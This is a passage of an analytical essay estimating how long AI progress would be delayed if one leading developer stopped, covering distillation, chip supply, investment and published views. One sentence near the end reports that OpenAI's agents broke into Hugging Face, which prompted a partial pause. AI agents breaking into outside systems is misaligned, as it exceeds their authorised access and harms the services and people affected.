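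The number of months such a saving is worth depends on how fast a developer's effective computing power grows, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If this grows by a factor of *g* each year, a *k*-fold saving is worth 12 × log *k* / log *g* months. A threefold saving is worth about six months if *g* is 10, and nine and a half if *g* is 4. These growth rates are only illustrations. The formula also assumes that distillation helps with every part of the work, so the true saving is probably smaller.

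A company that doesn't distill would make a useful comparison. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. But ByteDance has far more data of its own than a start-up, so a difference in their progress could have other causes.

Even with a precise figure for distillation, we would know little about the effect of a single American developer. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could distill OpenAI's models instead, and the agencies say these companies already use several developers' models. The Chinese companies accused of distilling are also usually not the next to reach a new capability. In the example, they are more like C than B, so slowing them down may not change when the capability first appears.

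### Chips, staff and investment

Chipmakers can't expand production quickly, so over a few months developers share a nearly fixed supply. Suppose four developers each use a quarter of it. If one stops and the others divide its share, each has a third more. By the same formula, with *g* at 10, that puts each about a month and a half ahead. This is close to the one month in the example, but it assumes the others get the chips immediately.

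If an AI developer stops training new models, its chips and researchers may not go to rivals. It will still need many of the chips if it keeps serving its customers. Its researchers might join a rival, but they might also stay to work on safety.

Over several years, a leader's success increases the supply of chips by attracting money for new data centers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and should reach $770 billion in 2026. OpenAI's success probably attracted some of that money, but nobody has shown how much. If B would have had 10% fewer chips without A's success, the formula gives a delay of about two weeks, or about three and a half months if B would have had half as many.

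A developer that stops now can't undo the investment it has already attracted, so stopping could have a much smaller effect than never having started. This is especially true of a company that backed an approach when few others believed in it, as OpenAI did with large language models. Without such a company, the rest of the field might have spent years on other approaches.

### What people have estimated

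Most published opinions describe the effect of one developer stopping without estimating it in months. In July 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking governments to help slow AI. They wrote that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*How to think about slowing AI* makes a similar but more detailed case for safety-minded developers. If such a company is in the lead and slows down now, it delays dangerous AI "slightly" but becomes irrelevant. Less careful companies then build the most dangerous systems, and the careful one no longer has a lead to buy time with when time is most valuable. Critics can reply that this argument depends on the company actually slowing down later. In the meantime, a safety-minded company may push its rivals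 to go faster. Anthropic, for example, ended GPT-4's long lead.

Whether a careful developer should stop can depend on how long stopping would delay the technology. Suppose the expected loss is 10 if careful developer A is first, and would be 13 if rival B were first on the same date. Suppose also that each month of delay gives researchers time to reduce the expected loss from B being first by 1. With a two-month delay that loss is 11, so A should carry on, but with a four-month delay it is 9, so A should stop.

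The few available estimates are informal. A commenter on *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* expects less trustworthy developers to be two to five months behind the leaders, and concludes that a year-long pause would need those developers' staff to join in. The estimate of the gap doesn't account for what the followers learn from the leaders.

*America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, considers what would happen if all the leading American developers slowed down together. If Chinese progress depends on American releases, a joint slowdown might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The post admits that this is speculation and calls for a measure of how much of each foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones.

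Nobody has a good estimate of how much one developer changes the timing. If one of the leading companies of 2026 dropped out, there is reasonable support for a delay of two or three months, before counting indirect effects. The delay could be longer because rivals would no longer learn from that company's work, or shorter because they could use the chips it freed up, but the evidence isn't good enough to say by how much.

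The companies hold much of the missing data. They know when they first reached each milestone, which may be months before a release, and which outside ideas they used. They could also train two small models that differ only in whether the training data includes a rival's outputs, which would measure the effect of distillation better than counting exchanges does. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to admit could collect some of this data without making it public.

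Pauses could also provide evidence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. An evaluator would need to know which projects stopped, for how long, and who used their chips in the meantime. They would also need forecasts of OpenAI's and its rivals' progress from before the pause.
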